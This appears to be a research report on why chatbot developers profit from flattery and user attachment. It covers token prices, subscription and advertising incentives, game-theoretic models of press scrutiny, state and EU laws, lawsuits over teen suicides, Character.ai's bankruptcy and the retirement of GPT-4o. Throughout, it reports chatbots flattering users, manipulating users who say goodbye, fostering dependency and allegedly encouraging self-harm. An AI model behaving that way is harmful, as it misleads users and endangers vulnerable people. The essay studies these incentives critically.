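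Low prices could also make reputation a weaker deterrent. The average price Ramp recorded for a million tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge, fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 about six months later. Companies told Ramp that they were steering staff away from the most expensive models because standard ones were good enough. If price competition cut the premium in the example from 10 to 5 a year, the chance of detection needed to deter the firm would double to 60%. Developers' costs are falling too, so their margins have probably shrunk less than their prices, if at all.

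### What each kind of revenue rewards

Consumer chatbots usually make money from flat subscriptions or advertising, which reward different behaviour. A subscriber who chats for three hours a day pays the same as one who chats for ten minutes, but costs the developer more in computing power. The developer wants both to renew, so it benefits from users' attachment but not from long conversations as such. With advertising, each extra message is another chance to show an advert. Anthropic described this incentive when it promised to keep Claude free of adverts.

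*Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (Kitson, 2026) describes a study published in October by America's National Bureau of Economic Research. After a year, between 20% and 45% of paying users were still with their original provider. Such customers can easily leave a chatbot that misleads them, but they also give the developer less to lose. If 45% of current subscribers stay each year, an income of 10 a year from them is worth about 7 today at a 10% discount rate, compared with 100 if they all stayed for ever. A good reputation can still attract replacements, but the calculation suggests why a developer might worry more about next month's cancellations than about whether its subscribers will trust it in five years.

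Investors add to this pressure by watching user numbers. OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). A more flattering chatbot might help reach such a target, if people do come back for flattery. But investors also care about business adoption, which Axios calls a key metric for them because it usually brings in more revenue than consumer use. The Daily Upside reports that OpenAI's leaders told staff in March 2026 to drop "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business tools. Four months later, with its stock-market listing apparently stalled, the company was preparing to announce that those tools had 10 million users.

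Selling to businesses does not remove the reward for heavy use either. Developers charge many companies by the token, so they earn more when a model writes more. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*, an item in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reports that Ramp's economist considers this a weakness of Anthropic's business model. Customers have a reason to use more tokens than they need only until they see the bill, and Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget on Claude by the spring. An assistant that welcomed every proposal enthusiastically and offered to start building it would probably use more tokens than one that advised against half of them. Unlike a lonely subscriber, a company that tracks its AI costs has a chance of noticing this.

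The stock market may also affect how much a developer will give up for good behaviour. In October, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). He also notes that a special class of shares lets the founders keep control, which should give them some freedom to disappoint investors.

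Business models contrast most sharply at the extremes. Five of the six companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested tried to manipulate users who said goodbye, and those apps earn their money from individual consumers. General developers are harder to classify. OpenAI is best known for a consumer product, but it said that businesses supplied over half of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. If business revenue were enough to make models candid, ChatGPT should by now be under nearly as much pressure as Claude. But that revenue comes from few customers. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies on Ramp, and that most of that 1% are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services.

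### One model or several personalities

If a developer had to sell everyone the same model, buyers who check for sycophancy would protect users who don't. A bank that refused to pay for a sycophantic model would make it unprofitable, and teenagers using the free version would benefit too.

Developers can sell the same underlying model with different behaviour for different customers. OpenAI's first fix for the flattering version of GPT-4o was to change ChatGPT's system prompt. Developers can use system prompts in the same way to give consumer and business products different instructions. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI also responded to the scandal with a plan to let users choose among several default personalities. Consumers could then choose whether to keep the praise, and business customers such as banks would not see it.

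The firm may not even need separate settings. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to behave badly only with the few simulated users who rewarded bad behaviour. A commercial model could likewise learn to offer corrections to people who paste in spreadsheets and support to people who write about their marriages. Business customers would then put pressure on the developer only over the behaviour they see, even though they buy from the same developer as everyone else.

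Pressure from business customers would still have some effect on the answers other users get. A developer that trained out false agreement for those customers might improve factual answers for everyone without reducing the model's praise, since false agreement and praise seem to be separate behaviours inside a model.

### When the press does the checking

People who cannot detect a fault themselves can rely on someone else to find it. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which journalists do this. AI companies make either a safe product or an unsafe one, and the safe one costs more to make. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow the press. Good journalism costs the user something and identifies a company's behaviour correctly most of the time, while bad journalism is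 free and no more accurate than a coin toss. Companies and users gradually copy whichever strategies do best.

From the payoffs in the model, one can work out how much a company gains by being safe:

advantage of being safe = (2q − 1) × b × x − c

Here q is the chance that good journalism is right, b is what the company earns when a user adopts its product, x is the share of users who follow good journalism, and c is the extra cost of safety. This is the reputation condition again, with (2q − 1) × x as the chance that misbehaviour loses the company a customer. In the researchers' main example, q is 0.9, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1, so safety pays if more than 31% of users follow good journalism. If safety costs twice as much, the threshold rises to 63%.

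Users have to find the journalism worth paying for. With the same numbers and a cost to the user of 0.1, they do so only while between about 41% and 82% of companies are safe. Below that range, users do better to avoid AI altogether. Above it, they do better to trust every company and save the money. Companies can then exploit them, unsafe products spread, and good journalism becomes valuable again. The populations in the model often repeat this cycle indefinitely. Of the more than a million starting points the researchers tried, 38.6% led to a state in which every company was unsafe and nobody used AI. In simulations of smaller populations, where a few individuals occasionally try a new strategy at random, the market could escape that state.

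The circle resembles the third possibility raised at the start, that firms reduce flattery after a scandal and return to it when attention fades. In the model, this happens even though everyone remembers the scandal, because users stop paying for warnings once they rarely need them.

The model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues probably overstates what the press can do about flattery. In the model, an unsafe product harms users, who want to avoid it once they know it is unsafe. But some users of a flattering chatbot will read that it is sycophantic and still decide that it is right about them. The model also leaves out biased reporting and has each user follow only one source. Journalists can report a ridiculous compliment, as they did in April 2025, but they would struggle to report on millions of private conversations in which a chatbot subtly took the user's side.

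### When competition serves each user

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* that, under certain conditions, competition can protect users even if no developer cares about them. In their model, each provider wants users to act in ways that suit the provider. The providers decide how their AIs will converse, and each user then picks the AI that is best for her.

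The main condition concerns the mixture of motives in the market. Each user's interests must be roughly a weighted sum of what the providers want from her:

user's benefit ≈ w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + a constant

F₁ is how well her action suits the first provider, and F₂ is how well it suits the second. None of the weights is negative. For example, a patient might want treatment that is both cheap and effective. One AI belongs to an insurer that cares only about cost, and another belongs to a clinic that cares only about results. Her interests are a mixture of the two providers' interests, although neither provider shares them.

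Suppose both AIs give her poor advice. Better advice would raise the weighted sum, which can rise only if at least one of its parts does, so the insurer or the clinic would gain from her receiving it. That provider can offer the better advice, and she will switch. Poor advice from both is therefore not a stable outcome. Collina and colleagues show that every stable outcome gives each user nearly as much as a perfectly loyal provider could if it used only the information that the relevant providers share.

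Flattery can make this argument fail in two ways. First, if every developer profits from approval and none from candour, no combination of their motives matches the user's interest in hearing that she is wrong. A single developer that profited when its users' decisions turned out well would fix this problem, and one that depends on business customers might come close. Second, the user must recognise the better advice and switch to it. Collina and colleagues assume that people try different models and learn which serves them best. The people who called a flattering AI "objective" had not learned that, so they would keep using it.

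The guarantee also depends on each provider being able to treat users differently. If every provider must offer one model to everyone, competition can fail completely. In one example, two users of two providers need the same piece of information. The first provider wants the first user to have it, but wants even more for the second user to give up and do nothing. The second provider wants the reverse. Anything either AI reveals reaches both users, so both providers prefer to reveal nothing useful, and both users do badly. A single model can work under the stricter condition that each provider's aims are a weighted sum of the users' interests, given some further assumptions about the conversation.

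This seems to contradict the case for a single model, in which the bank protects the teenagers. The difference is whether users can judge advice. If they all can, tailored models let providers compete for each user separately, while a shared model forces compromises. Collina and colleagues even show that a new user with different preferences can ruin a shared-model market that had served everyone else well. A large group of consumers who enjoy flattery could ruin the market for a bank in this way. But when many users cannot judge advice, tailoring gives them whatever they like, and they lose the protection of sharing a model with someone who checks.

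## What have lawsuits and regulation done to products that foster attachment?

A court or regulator can penalise a developer even when its users are satisfied or don't notice that its chatbot flatters them. By December 2026, lawsuits and new laws had changed how companies treat children and people who talk about suicide, but had done much less to stop chatbots from flattering adults or encouraging them to become attached.

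### What three laws require

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A general assistant such as ChatGPT may qualify, because the definition depends on what the system can do, regardless of how the company markets it. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or a firm's internal operations.

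The company running the chatbot must have a procedure to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the procedure must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that the chatbot is an AI. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

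An earlier draft of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed that clause before they passed the bill. Under the final version, a chatbot can urge a lonely adult to stay for another hour, provided the adult knows it is an AI and the company has the required suicide-prevention procedure in place.

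New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers AI systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life. Companies must look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users who show them to a crisis service. They must also remind all users, including adults, that they are not talking to a human. The reminder is required at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and every three hours if the conversation continues. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

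The reminders would help someone who had forgotten they were talking to a machine, but they will probably do little about flattery. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, endorsement swayed people just as much when the researchers said it came from an AI.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering the manipulation of adults. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if these techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to make a choice that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever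 is higher.

A companion app that used guilt to keep a depressed user talking all night might break this rule, but a regulator would have to prove that the technique was manipulative, changed what the user did and was likely to do significant harm. The chatbot that told a park visitor their litter was commendable would not break it, and none of the three laws prohibits ordinary flattery of adults.

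### An inquiry and a fine

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry therefore cannot itself end in a penalty, but the FTC could act later on what it learns. The orders give the FTC access to the companies' own tests, which customers cannot see.

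In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. The authority found that the company had lacked a legal basis for processing users' data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice and had not checked their ages.

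The findings concern data and age checks, although the authority was first worried about vulnerable people. Replika would have avoided these findings with a valid legal basis, a clear privacy notice and working age checks, even if adults had become just as attached to it.

### Families against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid the previous September, according to the complaint as summarised by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged and instructed him in self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

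In November 2025, the plaintiffs in seven other cases asked the California courts to handle their cases together with the Raines'. Five of the eight cases concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The request, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), describes a product that fostered dependency through a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", an insistence on continuing the conversation, and constant availability.

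Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. He included four newer cases and paused all twelve until a judge could take charge of them. OpenAI had supported the request, and the Raines had opposed it. Coordination spares the courts from examining the same product twelve times, but it stopped the Raines' case from moving ahead on its own.

By December the group had grown to 33 cases, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). *Case Update*, from Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the families, ties the coordinated cases to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the most flattering version of that model in April 2025. At least one newer case concerns conversations that took place after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether. Charbel Habib alleges that in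 March and April 2026 ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son Mathias, made dark statements to draw him in and romanticised death.

These are all allegations. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reports that the families are still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### Is a chatbot a product?

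Much of the California litigation depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, strict liability applies, and the families would have to show that a defect in it caused the harm, but not that OpenAI had been careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, explains the Raines' argument that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families will have to rely on other claims, such as negligence, which requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care.

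In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the companion app Character.ai to proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in its conversations. This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but harder to apply to flattery, which results from a company's training choices but consists entirely of words. A plaintiff would have to argue that the defect lay in the reward signals used in training, and would need the company's internal records to prove it.

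New EU product liability rules, which cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and count medically recognised harm to mental health as damage. Someone whose chatbot merely made them too sure of themselves would still have no claim.

### States against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. British Columbia sued in September. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight suits have the same lawyers and long identical passages. Together with Florida's suit, they put many of the same claims before nine state courts, which may rule differently.

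The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The complaints describe dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with violence and suicide. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users into using ChatGPT more and depending on it. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works.

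OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children. It also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average barely addresses the states' concern, which is about the minority who use it far more. OpenAI also wants policies that apply to the whole industry, which is reasonable because it could lose users to competitors if it alone were stricter.

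The states' suits address flattery more directly than the families' cases, because a state can bring a consumer protection claim without showing that a particular person died. But the claim is mainly about deception, so a company would be harder to accuse if it advertised its chatbot as warm, agreeable and sometimes wrong, even if the chatbot stayed the same. The court orders the states are seeking would matter more than the penalties, because they could require changes to the product.

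The states' earlier litigation against Meta suggests that such orders are possible but slow. The states sued in 2023 over the effects of social media on children, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. If the OpenAI cases take as long, they will end in 2029. They also have less political support so far. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general took part in the Meta litigation, while eight sued OpenAI in October, seven of them Republicans.

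### The rise and bankruptcy of Character.ai

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied chatbots' replies to farewells), founded Character Technologies and opened Character.ai to the public in September 2022. Users could invent a character, or choose one someone else had made, and talk to it for as long as they liked. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. By February 2025 it had 20 million monthly users, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, and made most of its money from a $9.99 monthly subscription.

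In August 2024, Google rehired the founders of Character.AI in a deal that Futurism puts at $2.7 billion. Two months later, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had formed a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the app's characters before he died by suicide. Her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company.

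Other families also sued, and in January 2026 Character.ai and Google agreed to settle several of the cases without disclosing the terms. The settlements left no verdict on whether the app's design had caused the deaths. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names Character.ai and both its founders as defendants.

The biggest change to the product came before the settlements. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that in October 2025 Character.ai announced it would limit users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day, then ban them from such conversations from 25 November. This was a year after the first lawsuit and more than three years after the app's launch. These restrictions are the clearest case so far of legal and public pressure making a company give up engagement. They left adults' access unchanged and did not address the app's manipulative replies to adults who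 say goodbye.

On 12 October 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said the app would close if nobody made a suitable offer.

### Why the company failed

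Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists financial figures that 404 Media reported from a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. The table converts the 2026 figures into monthly averages.

| Item | $ million per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
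| Highest revenue from all sources in any month | 5.3 |
| Highest revenue from subscriptions in any month | 2.8 |

The company's highest monthly revenue was less than its average monthly computing bill for 2026, even though by then it had moved to cheaper hardware and stopped developing its own models from scratch. It would have lost money even without paying lawyers or staff. The gap predates the first family's lawsuit, filed in October 2024, since computing costs far exceeded revenue throughout that year.

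The company probably spent less on lawyers than on computing. In August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Even if its revenue was at its record level, its total costs would have been at most $14.3 million a month. Subtracting average spending on computing and staff leaves less than $5 million a month for everything else, including legal fees. This estimate would be too low if the company left some legal costs or settlement payments out of its reported losses.

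*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. But according to Bot Mutiny, Koebler also found that many AI companies face the same kinds of costs and survive by raising more money or by using profits from advertising elsewhere. Lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers make it harder to raise money. They also led Character.ai to turn away users under 18, so it lost whatever revenue those users brought in through subscriptions and adverts. The most likely explanation for the bankruptcy is that high costs made the company dependent on new investors and legal trouble helped to drive them off.

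Attachment added to the company's costs, because subscribers paid a flat fee and the most attached ones were the most expensive to serve. In mid-2025 the company was earning about $30 million a year, or $1.50 for each of its 20 million monthly users, and spending about $120 million a year on computing, or $6 for each user. The product was extremely good at holding people's attention, but the company could not charge enough for it. The market pressure on the company therefore came from the expense of its conversations, and would have been the same if they had been good for people. A competitor with cheaper models could run the same kind of app at a profit.

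### The company fails and the app survives

Two buyers divided up the assets. Disney, which had earlier demanded that Character.ai stop using its characters, offered $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made an opening bid of $10 million for the app itself. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that this firm was created on 13 November, one day before Character.ai named it as the bidder. The judge made the firm reveal its backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

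Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction in December with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was in cash. With Disney's licence, Character.ai raised about 5% of its 2023 valuation. The sale still needs approval from the court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026. The company expects to complete the sale at the end of the month.

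The buyer will get the brand, the website, the apps and the AI models, and it plans to keep the service running. Users will keep their accounts, characters and old conversations. Unlike the tumour in the cancer comparison, which almost always dies with the body, the models may outlast the company and pass to a new owner, along with the relationships people have formed with them.

The new owner may also avoid the old lawsuits. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". If the court agrees, people with claims over past harm will generally have to seek payment from the bankrupt company and the proceeds of the sale. Smirks and Pangs would still be liable for what the app does under its ownership. But it would start with millions of users, a finished product and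 no debts from the years when the app was open to children, so bankruptcy could leave the product in a stronger position than before.

State officials have tried to attach conditions to the sale of Character.ai. They told the court that the company held the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale. The company says that no accounts or data of under-18 users will go to Smirks and Pangs. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the draft contract contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), a later article by Rijo, reports that the contract's promises about users' privacy end when the sale closes.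 The court could still impose its own conditions. The dispute has mostly been about privacy and children, and adults who talk to the same character every night are likely to find it unchanged in January.

### Delay, and harm that never reaches a court

The settlement over Sewell Setzer's death came almost two years after he died in February 2024. The Raines were still waiting for an outcome more than 19 months after their son's death. As in the earlier example with two firms, a penalty this slow deters much less, because OpenAI can release several versions of a model in 19 months.

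Companies do not always wait for a verdict before changing their products, though. OpenAI announced parental controls within days of the Raines' suit, and Character.ai barred minors before it settled. A lawsuit brings documents, headlines and worried investors as soon as a family files it, so delay weakens the financial penalty more than the embarrassment.

A bigger problem is that a company pays for only part of the harm it does. The cost to the company, valued at the time it makes its decision, is roughly:

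cost to the company = s × H / (1 + r)ᵗ

H is the total harm, s is the share of it that the company eventually pays for, r is the company's annual discount rate, and t is the number of years until it pays. Suppose a design that makes users more attached would earn 30 and do harm worth 100. If the company had to pay for all the harm immediately, it would reject the design. If it pays for a quarter of the harm after three years, at a discount rate of 10%, the cost is 100 × 0.25 / 1.331, or about 19, which is less than the 30 it earns, so it would adopt the design.

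Courts can compensate for this by awarding more than the harm in each case, as American courts sometimes do with punitive damages. In the example, the award would have to be 5.3 times the harm to make the company bear the full 100. But a company can't pay more than it has, and Character.ai's creditors will share the proceeds of an auction. A start-up that expects to run out of money anyway has little reason to fear a judgment three years away.

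Nobody knows the value of s for chatbots, but it is probably tiny. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is 1.2 million people a week. About the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT probably did not harm most of these people, and it may have helped some of them, but 33 coordinated lawsuits are still very few by comparison. To sue, a family has to find the conversations, connect them to what happened and persuade a lawyer that the case can succeed.

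For milder harm, s is effectively zero. If endorsement makes hundreds of millions of users slightly less willing to apologise, many friendships that might have recovered could end. No lawyer would take such a case, because each person's loss is small, hard to prove and partly their own doing.

The law therefore penalises the worst outcomes of the behaviour much more than the behaviour itself. A developer can respond by detecting talk of suicide, showing a helpline number and switching to a more careful model, while still training on users' approval as before. These measures are worth taking and may save lives, but they remove the advantage of flattery only in the conversations most likely to end in court.

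### Broad rules or a duty of care

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, has argued that policymakers should study the benefits and risks of AI companions further before restricting them. The mixed evidence on attachment described earlier gives this position some support, as do the users who credit a chatbot with helping them through a crisis. A rule broad enough to cover every chatbot that fosters attachment would also cover the ones that help. Complying with it would also be expensive, and large companies could afford that more easily than small ones.

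A rule against flattery would also require somebody to decide how much praise a person deserves, and even experienced teachers do not always agree about that. In the United States, a company could argue that the government was telling it what opinions to express.

California came close to passing such a rule in 2025. A second bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviours. These included putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety, which is nearly a definition of sycophancy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 243, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors. His objection was reasonable, because every large language model can sometimes be sycophantic, and a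 law requiring a model to be incapable of it would exclude them all.

A duty of care would avoid that problem by asking what the company did, without requiring a perfect result. The company would have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and the law would not list them in advance. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand put the idea in the form of an inequality. Someone is careless if they leave out a precaution when:

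B < P × L

B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that testing a new model for sycophancy would cost $1 million and would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, which is more than the cost of the test, so a company that skipped it would be careless.

A court could ask whether OpenAI acted reasonably in releasing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts and without a sycophancy test. It would not need to decide how much praise a user's business idea deserved. This approach would also reward developers for policing themselves, because a company that had run good tests and acted on the results would have a defence even if its model sometimes flattered people.

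A duty of care is vague, so a company cannot be sure what counts as reasonable until a court rules, perhaps years later. A cautious company might therefore drop a feature that did more good than harm. The duty also does not by itself address small harms. If only injured people can enforce it, a man who stopped speaking to his brother on a chatbot's advice will not be able to. A regulator that could demand a developer's test results before a release could act without waiting for a lawsuit.

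## Have models become less flattering since 2025?

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with models that flattered users less, but tests of many developers' models show no general decline in sycophancy since 2024. Even OpenAI took more than nine months after the April 2025 rollback to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and during that time it brought the model back once because users demanded it.

### The slow end of GPT-4o

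OpenAI replaced HH, the over-flattering April update, with GG, a March version that was still sycophantic. GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. Flattery survived because the version that had it also had useful abilities, much as a harmful gene can spread because it sits close to a beneficial one.

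HH's compliments had been easy to ridicule. When one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised. The exchange appears in a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. More serious harm took longer to come to light, partly because OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The *New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

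In August 2025, about three months after the rollback, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media later compared it with GPT-4o and judged it better at recognising mental health problems. GPT-5 still failed to notice harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

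OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o as soon as GPT-5 arrived. But some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

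OpenAI therefore changed its mind within days of complaints, both when users mocked a flattering model and when they missed one. Listening to the most vocal customers makes a firm's models more candid only if those customers want candour. The users who missed the flattering model also gave OpenAI a financial reason to listen, since they now had to pay at least $20 a month to keep it.

In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent all employees an urgent announcement called a "Code Orange". He wrote that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set goals, including a 5% rise in daily users by the end of the year. In the same month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company prepared to allow erotic conversations for adults.

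Altman raised the alarm to "code red" in December, after Google released Gemini 3 to widespread praise. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* reports that he delayed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so staff could concentrate on ChatGPT itself. He wanted it to be faster, more reliable and more personal.

Neither alarm included an instruction to make ChatGPT more flattering, and a more capable model could have been enough to meet the target for daily users. Participants in the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o. But people who return for reassurance count toward such a target just as much as people who return for better answers. Within about two months of releasing a less validating model, OpenAI's managers were treating its failure to connect with users as a competitive problem.

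OpenAI announced in late January 2026 that it would permanently retire GPT-4o, and did so on 13 February. Its public reason was that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chatted with the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at about 100,000 people, but according to the *Journal* it could be several hundred thousand. In internal meetings, officials also said the company had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and would rather move people to safer models. Lawyers for the families suing OpenAI credited their lawsuits with bringing about the retirement.

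These reasons are compatible, but the usage figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from the free version and subscribers had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Few people would use any model under those conditions. The low figure does show that OpenAI could retire the model without losing much revenue, when keeping it meant more legal risk. In October, Altman had acknowledged that the model harmed some users but promised that paying adults would keep it, at least for now, a promise OpenAI kept for about three months.

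More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement. One user told the *Journal* that the model had talked him out of suicide, and others began to build their own versions using OpenAI's API, which lets programmers send prompts directly to a model. A victims' group, the Human Line Project, said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it had collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, so its share of the cases does not by itself prove that it was more dangerous than its competitors.

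OpenAI has continued to make ChatGPT more personal since then. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default in May 2026, draws on earlier chats, uploaded files and, with the user's permission, email. It also asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions, which should shorten some conversations. The personalisation is the riskier change, because OpenAI said after the April 2025 rollback that remembering a user had in some cases made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

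### What developers report about their own models

By October 2025 OpenAI had added a safety test for emotional reliance, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*. A language model grades replies on whether they break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more demanding version. Another model plays a user in an extended conversation and adapts to what the chatbot says. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with OpenAI's rules. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. It also did better on a separate test of emotional reliance among users under 18.

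These scores cannot show a trend since 2025. OpenAI warns that readers should not generally compare scores from different system cards, because it keeps changing the prompts, graders and rules. Readers can tell that each model beat the one before it, but not how much the latest model has improved on GPT-4o.

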